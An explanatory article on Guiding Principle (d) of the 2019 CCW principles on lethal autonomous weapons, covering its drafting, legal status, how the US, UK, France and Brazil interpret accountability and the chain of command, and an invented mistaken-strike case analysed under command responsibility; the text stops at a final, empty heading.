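# Accountability and the chain of command: Guiding Principle (d) on lethal autonomous weapons systems

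## What the principle says and how it was adopted

Guiding Principle (d) is one of eleven short principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in Geneva in November 2019. Under this principle, someone must be accountable for what a new weapon does, and one way to ensure this is to keep the weapon within a human chain of command.

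The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members, the High Contracting Parties, began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to any party to the treaty, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The group's mandate requires it to work and adopt its reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. The texts that pass usually contain wording that governments with opposed aims can each accept.

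LAWS are, broadly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. States had no agreed definition when they adopted the principles, and the group did not provisionally agree on one until December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

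### The wording

The principle is a single sentence: accountability for "developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system" in the CCW's framework "must be ensured in accordance with applicable international law", including by operating such systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

Principle (d) is easiest to understand alongside principle (b), under which humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out holding the weapon itself accountable. Principle (d) then requires accountability, but its main clause does not specify who must ensure it, who must be held accountable, or to whom. A commander, an operator, a programmer or the state as a whole would each fit the wording.

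"Accountability" is also wider than any one legal doctrine. It covers every way of being answerable for an act or decision, including explanation, investigation, discipline, punishment and reparation. State responsibility is a state's liability for a breach of international law attributable to it, and it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. The state must usually stop the breach and repair the harm. Individual criminal responsibility applies to a person who commits or takes part in a crime such as a war crime. It generally requires a guilty state of mind, so there may be nobody to convict if a weapon malfunctions in a way that nobody intended or foresaw. Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Principle (d) mentions none of these doctrines by name, and a state could claim to honour it through any of them,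 or through an internal inquiry alone.

The principle's phrase "developing, deploying and using" covers work done well before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes a weapon's life as running from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to use and an assessment afterwards, with accountability connecting the stages. The three verbs cover much of that range, though not obviously the assessment after use, and they leave out buying or exporting a weapon. The only means of accountability that the principle names, a chain of command, concerns the operation of weapons. A software engineer at a contractor who trains the model that recognises targets usually works outside any military chain of command, so the principle calls for accountability for that engineer's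 work without naming a means of securing it. Participants in the 2018 talks asked about holding developers accountable, and delegations reaffirmed that individuals could be held accountable under existing law at every stage of development and deployment, but they did not explain how.

Principle (d) applies to "any emerging weapons system", without the words "lethal" or "autonomous", so a government cannot avoid it by arguing that its drone falls outside some definition of LAWS. But "emerging" is also undefined. One of the weapons presented to the group in 2018 was an anti-tank artillery system that had by then been in service for fifteen years. Its warhead releases two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors and attacks if it detects a target. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. Some delegations thought existing weapons were outside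 the group's subject, while others held that the systems under discussion already existed, so states could disagree about whether the principle applies to a weapon like this one.

The next words, "in the framework of the CCW", narrow the sentence again. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for the British disarmament group Article 36, calls the principle awkwardly worded and objects to this phrase in particular. The CCW deals mainly with hostilities in armed conflict. Tying accountability to the CCW pushes human rights law into the background, although that law is fundamental when police or border forces use weapons outside armed conflict.

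The phrase "applicable international law" refers to whatever law already binds the state concerned and creates no new rule. That law differs from state to state. Neither the United States nor Russia, for example, is a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court. States also disagreed about which bodies of law were relevant, and the word "applicable" let every delegation keep its position. According to *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018), a campaigner's report on the August 2018 talks, the United States and Russia argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to it. A year later, the *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2019) still recorded a range of views on whether human rights law and international criminal law were relevant to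 the group's work.

The words "including through" make the chain of command one means of ensuring accountability among others, which could include courts, investigations, compensation schemes and technical records. Delegations suggested in 2018 that establishing accountability after an attack might require a weapon's actions to be recordable, auditable or explainable, but the principle does not include such a requirement.

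In 2018, delegations discussed a much more demanding version of the "responsible chain of human command and control". They spoke of a double principle of command and subordination, under which humans would set and adjust a weapon's mission and decide when and where to use force, and a communication link, even an intermittent one, would have to connect the weapon to the chain of command. The principle includes none of these conditions. In the 2019 talks, delegations disagreed about whether a human must supervise a weapon in real time, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow it. The Chair's summary from the GGE on LAWS nevertheless notes that all weapons must be kept within a responsible chain of human command and control. So the phrase, as delegations used it, could cover a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

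The principle's effect depends heavily on how LAWS are defined. One characterisation discussed in 2018 described a system that is neither under human control after activation nor subordinate to the chain of command. Under that definition, LAWS cannot operate within a chain of command, so the principle comes close to prohibiting them. If LAWS are simply weapons that select their own targets after launch, the principle permits them as long as a commander is accountable for the launch.

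States agreed on the wording of principle (d) without agreeing on the problem behind it. ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) describes two camps. Some states fear an accountability gap, in which grave or unlawful harm occurs and no person can properly answer for it. Others think state and individual criminal responsibility are enough because humans still develop, acquire and deploy the weapons. Moyes finds some use in principle (d) here, since it implies that any such gap would come from faulty human management and not from the technology as such. But Moyes also identifies a harder case, in which a military authorises a system to operate with so much freedom that the commander remains formally accountable for results for which the commander is not reasonably responsible. The chain of command would then identify someone who had no real say in the outcome. This objection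 to principle (d) seems right on the text alone, because "responsible" qualifies the chain and nothing in the sentence limits what the chain may authorise.

### "Responsible command" before autonomous weapons

The idea of responsible command is much older than the GGE. The Hague Regulations of 1907, repeating a rule from 1899, applied the laws, rights and duties of war to militias and volunteer corps that met four conditions. The first was "to be commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". The others were to have a recognisable emblem, carry arms openly and respect the laws of war.

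The two Additional Protocols of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions kept the idea of responsible command. Article 43 of Protocol I defines a party's armed forces as all its organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party for the conduct of its subordinates, and requires them to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. Protocol II, on civil wars, applies to rebel groups only if, among other things, they are under responsible command and hold enough territory to carry out sustained operations and implement the Protocol.

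In all three treaties the phrase helps to define an armed force, or an armed group organised enough for the rules to bind it in practice. It describes a structure in which subordinates take orders from their superiors and answer to them. This is different from command responsibility, though the two are easily confused. A force can be under responsible command while no commander is criminally liable, and showing that a force has a proper command structure does not establish who is answerable for a particular strike.

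The treaties were also written for human subordinates, who, unlike a munition, can refuse an unlawful order, give evidence and go to prison. Principle (b) and principle (i), which warns against anthropomorphising the technology, are reasons not to treat the weapon as a junior member of the chain. The more consistent reading of (d) is that the weapon's operators belong to the chain and the weapon is their instrument. However, the 2018 report does not connect the phrase to the Hague or Geneva texts, so the evidence for a link is shared vocabulary, not documented drafting intent.

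### From item (c) to principle (d)

The GGE's first report, in November 2017, already had a sentence on responsibility. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict. That sentence was shorter than principle (d) and in one respect clearer, since it named the responsible party.

The group met twice in 2018 under Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, contains no list of principles, but it includes most of the elements of Principle (d): the language of command and subordination, the need for a link between weapon and chain of command, and accountability throughout a weapon's life. Anthony Gillespie, an engineer and invited expert, said that military systems, unlike civilian ones, will always be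 part of a command and control chain. Delegations asked how accountability differs from responsibility and which mattered more for the discussion, but the principles use both words without defining them.

The list took shape in the last days of August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), an archive maintained by the disarmament programme of a women's peace league, lists draft conclusions dated 29, 30 and 31 August and a further version dated 1 September. Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, describes delegations practically rewriting the Chair's text on 30 August and struggling with terms the Chair had introduced late, such as "human agency" and "technology lighthouse mechanism". It is not established who proposed the chain-of-command phrase. The Chair's summaries report views without naming the delegations that held them,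 and Acheson does not name a proposer. The April summary does show that the idea was circulating months before the final drafting.

The GGE on LAWS listed ten "Possible Guiding Principles" in paragraph 21 of its 2018 report, with the accountability sentence as item (c). Paragraph 23(e) of the same report contains a very similar sentence, but it requires accountability only for "the use of force in armed conflict", so it leaves out development. It also omits the phrase about the CCW's framework and does not expressly describe the chain of command and control as "human". The sentence that became principle (d) therefore covers more activities and is more explicit about people. Paragraph 23(a) states explicitly that humans must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. In 23(h), the group called for more work to clarify the "accountability threads" through a weapon's life, in effect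 admitting that its agreed sentences had not done so.

Few people who wanted action on autonomous weapons were happy with the outcome. By Acheson's account, most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty in 2019, and Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate for one. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead. Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States blocked anything beyond further discussion. Acheson adds that few delegations had expected to negotiate principles, and that confusion spread on the Friday as they realised they were about to agree text that governments could later use to limit the debate. The meeting ended at 1:10 on Saturday morning, according to ICT4Peace (2018). Acheson is a committed campaigner for a ban, but the official report confirms the main point of this account, as it recommends only another round of talks on the existing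 mandate.

The Chair's summary, however, records that delegations valued the principles as an "early harvest". On 3 September, the UN Secretary-General welcomed the agreement in a press release catalogued by the UN as *Secretary-General welcomes consensus on possible guiding principles* (2018).

In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human–machine interaction, which it placed third. Item (c) therefore became (d), with its wording unchanged. The new principle was more contentious. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* describes the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objecting to any mention of "human control" in it, and the final version has none. Principle (d) still refers to "human command and control". The two expressions are similar, but command and control is ordinary military language for authority over forces,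 while "human control" had become the slogan of those who wanted a person involved in each decision to select and attack a target.

The High Contracting Parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. The principles are in the third annex to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) of that meeting.

### Legal status

The endorsement was a political act, and the word "must" in principle (d) adds political weight but no legal obligation. The principles are not a protocol to the CCW, and no state has signed or ratified them. A state that ignored principle (d) would not breach international law for that reason alone. It might well breach the law the principle refers to, such as the duty to prosecute war crimes, but that law binds it anyway.

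The opening paragraph of the list limits it further. The group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government can support principle (d) and still argue for a treaty, a weaker declaration or nothing more. Governments and campaigners therefore disagreed about what the list was for. The EU said, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that the principles were meant to guide how states act, and it encouraged governments to take them into account in national practice. The campaigning organisation Article 36 reads the opening paragraph more narrowly, as guidance for the group's further work and not as an end in itself. The text supports this reading, since it refers to guiding "the continued work of the Group", but it does not prevent governments from applying the principles at home as well.

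## How governments say they apply the principle

In 2020 the GGE's Chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments to explain in writing how they understood the eleven principles and put them into practice at home. The pandemic had made that year's meetings uncertain, and written papers could keep the discussion going, as Laura Bruun explains in a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists commentaries from China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and smaller states such as Guatemala and Mauritius. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers in all, while Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, a paper for Article 36, counts 30 from states.

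Governments were describing their own practice in the commentaries, so these are good evidence of what each government thinks the principles require, but weaker evidence of what its forces do.

### Common ground in 2020

Kārkliņš published a paper on common ground before the group's September meeting. Bruun reports six points from it. IHL applies to LAWS, and the principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement that the law requires, and they need national measures to ensure lawful use. Their legal reviews of new weapons must consider this technology's unusual features. The CCW remains the right forum.

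None of the six points is specifically about accountability or the chain of command. The closest is the call for national measures, which leaves each government to choose its own. Minor identifies the point on human involvement as the main common ground in the commentaries, but there states agree that work remains to be done, and they could agree on that while expecting the work to produce opposite results.

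The 2019 Chair's summary of the Group of Governmental Experts notes "divergent views" on whether autonomy in weapons could lead to an accountability gap for violations of international law. It does not name the delegations or give numbers. According to Bruun, how to prevent such a gap was still among the group's most divisive questions a year later.

### Accountability through military discipline

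The most detailed national reading of principle (d) is in the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). The United States takes the principle to mean that states must make state and individual responsibility effective through practical measures, one of which is the military chain of command. It lists five general practices that help:

- conducting operations under a clear operational chain of command;
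- subjecting members of the armed forces to military law and discipline;
- having procedures for reporting incidents that may involve violations;
- assessing, investigating or otherwise reviewing those incidents;
- imposing disciplinary and punitive measures where appropriate.

Nothing in this list is particular to autonomous weapons. An army that follows it for artillery can follow it for LAWS without changing anything.

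Three further practices concern the weapon itself. The first is rigorous testing and training, so that commanders and operators understand the weapon's likely effects. The second is to set procedures and doctrine for its use, which give people a standard they can be held to under domestic law. The third is to follow that training and doctrine and refrain from unauthorised uses or modifications. These measures make it easier to hold someone accountable when a strike goes wrong, because investigators can compare what the commander and operator did with what the rules required. They help less if everyone followed the rules and the weapon still hit the wrong target.

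The US conclusions under principle (b) address some of these points. The United States concludes that a state is responsible for all acts that members of its armed forces commit, including with autonomous weapons. Designers, developers, officials who authorise purchase or deployment, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own "decisions governed by IHL", and using a machine does not excuse a violation. This list includes people outside the chain of command, such as designers. But the words "governed by IHL" could exclude much of a designer's work, since IHL mainly regulates the conduct of armed conflict, and the United States does not specify which design decisions it means.

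The United States further limits responsibility by concluding that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". The phrase "as such" leaves open the possibility that a violation could still occur in some of these cases. The United States also holds that a commander must consider the weapon's performance and the likely presence of civilians when judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who knew that a weapon often mistook buses for armoured vehicles, and launched it into a town anyway, could not simply call the result a malfunction. However, the United States would judge the commander on the information available at the time. If the test results were good and the commander relied on them in good faith, an unforeseen failure would not by itself put anyone in breach of IHL.

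This affects the five general practices too, because the reporting and investigation procedures apply to "potential violations". A strike that kills civilians would often look like a potential violation at first, and so would trigger an inquiry. If the inquiry found a malfunction, punishment would depend on whether someone had skipped the training, ignored the doctrine or altered the weapon. The US list does not include compensation or a public explanation, either of which could provide some accountability where nobody was at fault.

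The United States also accepts that a commander may lawfully use a weapon that selects targets the commander did not know about when activating it. Its example is an active protection system, which detects incoming projectiles and fires at them. The commander has to limit the risk in other ways, for instance by monitoring the weapon, issuing warnings or using munitions that destroy themselves if they miss. On this reading, the chain of command is responsible for deciding to activate the weapon under those conditions, even if no one in it chose the particular target.

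The US commentary cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, updated 2017), for US practices on human–machine interaction. The version reissued in January 2023 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive therefore gives duties to people at several levels, including some who act years before any strike. These duties are internal, and the directive is better evidence that the Pentagon has allocated responsibility than that anyone has been held accountable for a failure.

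### Who answers for the design

The United Kingdom also relies on existing military structures, but it identifies the accountable people differently. Its *UK Intervention* of 2023, a statement to the GGE on responsibility and accountability, describes building accountability into every stage of a weapon's life. The stages run from concept and early development through legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy the weapon under a command structure and rules of engagement. This process draws on technical standards, testing, training and an analysis of which functions to give to the human and which to the machine.

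Once a weapon is in use, the UK places accountability with its trained operators and with commanders at every level for their decisions. They carry out their responsibility through the chain of command. Orders, directives and standard operating procedures set out the details. The UK offered this as good practice for other states developing such weapons.

A year later the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* repeated most of this and clarified that the life-cycle approach does not move accountability from commanders to developers. Developers must instead work to a specification that lets the user rely on the weapon in a way that supports accountability. Personnel who decide to use the weapon must learn in training what effect to expect and that they remain accountable for it. The UK's 2023 wording could be read as making the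 specialists who advise commanders accountable as well, but in the 2024 wording they only give advice.

The UK's firm rule that the commander answers for a strike makes responsibility clear. It prevents software engineers, testers and commanders from blaming one another, as they could if they all shared responsibility. The rule can be unfair, however, if the commander receives wrong information. If a contractor's tests overstated how reliably a weapon could recognise a tank, the commander would answer for an error that he or she could not have discovered. The UK responds by demanding more of the process before deployment, including field testing, a new review whenever the weapon or its setting changes, and channels for feedback and reporting. But it does not explain in either statement who answers if that process fails, beyond the general point that the state is responsible for its wrongful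 acts.

Bruun records that Brazil, Germany and the United States all suggested in 2020 that the group consider the accountability of designers and developers. The UK, by contrast, would keep these people outside command accountability. Germany and the United States also mentioned rigorous testing and user training as ways to improve accountability at national level. Governments therefore do not divide over developers in the same way as they do over new law, since Brazil and the United States both raised the issue although Brazil wanted a treaty and the United States did not.

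### Weapons outside any chain of command

France uses the chain of command to distinguish the weapons that it says no state should have. Its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) divides LAWS into two classes. A "fully" autonomous weapon can act without human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or changing its programme or mission without human approval. A "partially" autonomous weapon can identify and engage targets, but only while carrying out tasks that the military command has assigned within a specific framework.

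France holds that fully autonomous weapons would contravene principle (d), along with (b) on human responsibility and (c) on human–machine interaction. It wanted states to commit not to develop, acquire or use such weapons.

The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* gives similar reasons for France's decision to renounce LAWS, by which it means fully autonomous weapons. The committee says that using them would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how its armed forces are used. It adds that such weapons would offer no assurance of compliance with IHL and would go against French military ethics. The constitutional argument implies that the chain of command keeps the armed forces under government control, as well as identifying whom to punish.

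For partially autonomous weapons, France links principles (b) and (d) to a requirement to "maintain a chain of responsibility, command and internal control". Under principle (c), it separately requires humans to define and approve the rules of use, the rules of engagement and a precise framework for each mission, and to make the critical decisions over the use of force.

Most armed forces could probably accept the French prohibition easily, since few commanders would want a weapon that sets its own objectives and answers to nobody. The UK makes a comparable promise. It told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and it defines these as weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. When the definition of a forbidden weapon includes the absence of accountability, a government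 can keep any weapon for which it has named a responsible officer. The French definition is more substantive because it also covers what the weapon does, such as rewriting its own mission. Even so, it would class the anti-tank munition that scans an area and attacks what it finds as partially autonomous at most, although nobody can recall the munition after release.

France kept the same boundary in its later submission to the UN, which proposes ruling out weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" (France, 2024). Because of the word "completely", a weapon with a weak or intermittent link to its commanders would still be permitted, subject to the safeguards for partially autonomous weapons.

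### Human control as a separate requirement

Brazil agrees that accountability involves using autonomous weapons under rules of engagement and within chains of command, but it denies that this is enough. It makes this argument in two working papers from August 2020. FUNAG, a foundation linked to the Brazilian foreign ministry, reproduces both in full in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

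Brazil begins by distinguishing human judgement from human control. People in the chain of command exercise judgement when they decide whether to deploy a weapon, with what training, under which rules and in what circumstances. Control concerns the operation of the weapon, including its operating modes and the ability to step in. With an ordinary weapon, judgement and control usually go together, because a soldier who decides to fire at a truck also aims at it. With an AI weapon, Brazil argues, programmers and operators only set goals and rules, and the software makes its own decisions within them. After activation, the operator may not be sure what the weapon will attack, or when or where.

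Everyone in a chain of command may act carefully and in good faith and still contribute to an attack that none of them intended. Brazil concludes that judgement without meaningful control may not be enough to comply with international humanitarian law, and that a responsible chain of command "cannot outsource" compliance to machines. It wants humans to be able to supervise, intervene in and stop an attack. It also calls for clarity about the causal link between a person's conduct and a violation, which is difficult to establish if software made the decisive choice.

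Brazil gives the practical example of requiring a supervisor to enter a password before a weapon can switch from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode. This rule would identify who authorized the switch and make the decision deliberate. It would not give the supervisor any influence over what the weapon did next, so by Brazil's own reasoning it would not be enough on its own.

Brazil describes autonomous weapons as learning and reprogramming themselves, and therefore as unpredictable in the long run. That argument does not apply to a munition with fixed software, but Brazil's point about not knowing the eventual target applies to both kinds of weapon. Brazil makes an exception for defence against threats such as incoming missiles, where a human has no time to approve each shot, so its position on missile defence is not far from the American one. It wants tighter control over offensive use,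 especially in populated areas.

The disagreement is sharper when a commander sends a weapon to search a town for targets. If the commander tested the weapon properly, took precautions and made a reasonable decision on the available information, the United States would not consider an unforeseen malfunction a violation. Brazil would ask whether anyone could have stopped the attack, and would consider it a failure in itself if no one could. It wanted a new CCW protocol with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, and it described putting principles (c) and (d) into practice as the guiding thread of its proposals.

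States disagree mainly about whether a working military chain of command is enough to satisfy principle (d). The United States and the United Kingdom hold that it is, provided the weapons are tested, the people are trained and the orders are enforceable. Brazil holds that even a fully working hierarchy does not satisfy the principle if nobody controls the weapon. France takes a position between these, combining a ban on weapons outside the chain of command with a requirement, under another principle, for human control of the rest.

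The terms a state uses do not reliably show which side it is on. Human Rights Watch (2020), which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the September meeting that use of the term "human control" was widespread. Bruun found that Brazil and a largely European group preferred that term, while the UK and the United States favoured "human–machine teaming". Yet by 2024 the UK said that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", while denying in the same document that there was any gap in how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The UK treats control as something that good procedures under existing law will produce, whereas Brazil wants a separate legal obligation that a state could breach even if its procedures were good.

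Governments' views on whether existing law is sufficient are a better guide, though they concern more than principle (d). In 2020, according to Bruun, Australia, the UK and the United States thought existing law was sufficient, while Brazil and Venezuela thought it was not. Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries, worried that autonomy makes it harder for users to predict a weapon's effects. The Movement wanted a legally binding instrument, which Australia, India, Israel, the UK and the United States opposed. Austria told the UN in 2024 that it would promote a treaty prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating all others to ensure meaningful human control. None of these positions is an interpretation of the principle's sentence on accountability.

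In 2020, Russia submitted a commentary, but Bruun records that it wanted the talks postponed until delegates could meet in person and that it took no part in the September meeting. Russia may not have shared whatever common ground the other delegations found there.

Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on collecting national practice. Brazil asked states to share their directives, rules of engagement, chains of command and accountability measures. The United States wanted the group to set out good practices under principle (d), and the United Kingdom offered its own procedures for a similar collection. Brazil saw this as a step towards a treaty. But the US delegation argued that "form must follow function" and that choosing the form of an outcome before working through the substance would be counterproductive, in a statement to the September meeting, *Group of Governmental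 Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020).

The group could not agree on a report from this round of work. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes the summary that Gjorgjinski, the North Macedonian diplomat who had succeeded Kārkliņš as Chair, issued instead in April 2021. The summary again refers to applying IHL through a chain of responsible command and control, wording that Brazil and the United States could both accept.

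## Testing the chain of command on a mistaken strike

An invented strike makes it easier to judge whether a working chain of command is enough. A commander authorises a munition to search a five-by-five-kilometre area for tanks for 40 minutes and to select its own targets. The munition destroys a civilian truck and kills the driver. In tests, it had mistaken 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones in clear air and 15% in dust.

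Those rates apply to each vehicle, so the risk grows with traffic. If ten civilian vehicles come into view before any tank does, and the errors are independent, the chance that the munition selects at least one of them is about 18% in clear air (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 80% in dust (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Even these figures may mislead, because an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, as Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. There is also no agreement on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate.

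An operator launched the munition on the commander's order, and a contractor developed the recognition software. The case has three versions. In the first, the commander knew the 15% figure and ordered the launch in dust anyway. In the second, the figure reached the procurement office but not the unit, which also launched in dust. In the third, the air was clear, and the munition failed through a fault nobody could have foreseen.

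### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility seems the obvious doctrine to apply. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I makes superiors answerable if they knew, or had information that should have told them, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under their command or control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a similar failure a basis for criminal liability. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, identifies three elements common to these and similar texts:

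- a relationship of superior and subordinate;
- the superior's knowledge, actual or constructive, of crimes that the subordinate committed or was about to commit;
- the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent and repress them.

"Constructive" knowledge is knowledge that the law treats a person as having. Under Article 28, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes, but a civilian superior must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

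The invented case fails on the first element because the munition picked out the truck, and a munition is not a subordinate. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC looked for "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the authorities. Signs of such control included the power to promote, discipline and investigate members of a force. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) disagree in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, arguing that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon closely resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can withdraw the weapon, replace it, or limit its area and time of operation. Spadaro replies that commanders make those decisions about every weapon they have. Buchan and Tsagourias's reasoning would therefore make an artillery shell a subordinate too, so Spadaro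 seems to have the stronger argument.

Even if a court accepted the munition as a subordinate, command responsibility would still require a complete crime by someone punishable, including a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. If the operator is treated as the subordinate instead, an operator who launches believing the targets will be tanks has committed no crime for the commander to prevent. The doctrine therefore fails in all three versions, even against the commander who knew about the dust.

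Timing makes this worse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on how legislatures could oversee such systems, notes that a commander authorises an attack before the system carries it out, and that the system may act too fast for any warning to reach the commander before the harm. The "should have known" standard is broad, but it requires that there was something the commander could have known.

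The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate is guilty. If an operator deliberately directed the munition at a column of refugees and the commander ignored the crime, Article 28 would cover the commander as usual. Spadaro also considers the doctrine useful for setting out what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use autonomous weapons.

### The decision to launch

A more promising reply is that commanders can answer for their own decision to launch, without anyone treating the weapon as a soldier. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this reasoning to moral blame. On this view, the commander had the control and foresight that blame requires, because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that a system operating by itself might make mistakes. This is persuasive if the commander knew the 15% figure. As a general rule it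 goes too far, since every commander knows that some bombs go astray, and few people would blame a commander for every stray bomb.

Criminal law requires more than foreseeing that mistakes are possible. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that people who use a weapon intending to attack civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, could be criminally responsible. The commander who launched in dust may have had neither that intent nor that knowledge. He or she took a serious risk in an attack on tanks, and lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime.

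Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires that a person mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read this as excluding recklessness. But in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) treats as open whether recklessness is enough. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof concludes that nobody is directly liable if no one intended the violation or acted recklessly, which leaves room to convict a reckless commander.

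With ten civilian vehicles in the dust, the 80% chance of a mistake is a grave risk but not a certainty, so a court that accepted recklessness could convict where the ICC probably would not. With forty vehicles, the chance rises above 99%, and a commander who knew both the traffic and the munition's error rate in dust could hardly deny knowing that the weapon would target a civilian vehicle. The prosecution would still have to show that this was an attack on civilians, or that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive for an attack on tanks.

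### Who answers in each version

The chain of command works best when the commander knew the dust figure, because the commander then had real choices. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, discusses a similar anti-tank weapon and defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. At a minimum, commanders must be able to understand the weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict where and for how long it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. If the weapon makes somewhat more mistakes than a person would, the commander could keep it on roads far from towns, use it when traffic is light or set up roadblocks.

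The commander in the invented case limited the area and the time, but without regard to dust and traffic, so the limits did little to protect civilians. Waiting for clear air would have cut the error rate from 15% to 2%. The commander has probably breached the duty to take feasible precautions and could face military discipline. A war crimes conviction is less certain, because of the dispute over recklessness and because, as Bo and colleagues observe, failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime.

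An operator who knew the error rate might share some of the blame, while one who did not would have to explain the launch but answer for little else. The developer measured and reported the error rate, so it is not obviously at fault. The state is responsible if the launch breached IHL, because the armed forces are an organ of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* bases this on Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which it does not matter who or what carried out the attack.

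If the dust figure reached only the procurement office, blame is much harder to place. The commander did not knowingly take the risk. But Miller notes that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information, and one who launched into dust without asking how the weapon performed there may have neglected that duty. A commander who asked and received only the 2% figure fulfilled it. Higher command could then face discipline for failing to train the unit on the weapon's limits.

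The procurement official did not order the attack and may have broken only an office rule. The developer can show that it delivered the test results, and the operator had no reason to doubt the weapon. Bo and colleagues find it unclear when the acts or omissions of developers and people involved in acquiring a weapon amount to taking part in a war crime, and an official who mislaid a test report would probably not be prosecuted.

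The state is still responsible if one of its offices failed to inform another, because it answers for both. But the breach may be difficult to identify. The official did not pass on the figure, the training staff did not notice that it was missing, and the commander may not have asked. Bo and colleagues warn that it may be hard to establish when and where an agent of the state committed a breach and how several breaches are connected.

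Boulanin and Bo also point out that states accept the need for a responsible chain of command without being clear about what one looks like for autonomous weapons. They therefore call on states to draw up a "scheme of responsibility" that sets out what each person does and where their role begins and ends. The scheme might name an officer who must send all test results to a unit before the unit receives the weapon. If the dust figure then went missing, investigators would know whom to question first. This seems the most useful proposal for this version of the case, and it requires no new theory of guilt.

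Boulanin and Bo also want traceability, so that investigators can link a weapon's behaviour to the decisions of the people who built and used it. They suggest that a ban on unacceptable weapons should cover designs that make this impossible, which could include machine learning that nobody can explain. Such a ban could deny armed forces the military benefits that opaque methods such as deep learning could offer. Digital logs, however, might make some strikes easier to reconstruct.

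### When nobody could have foreseen the fault

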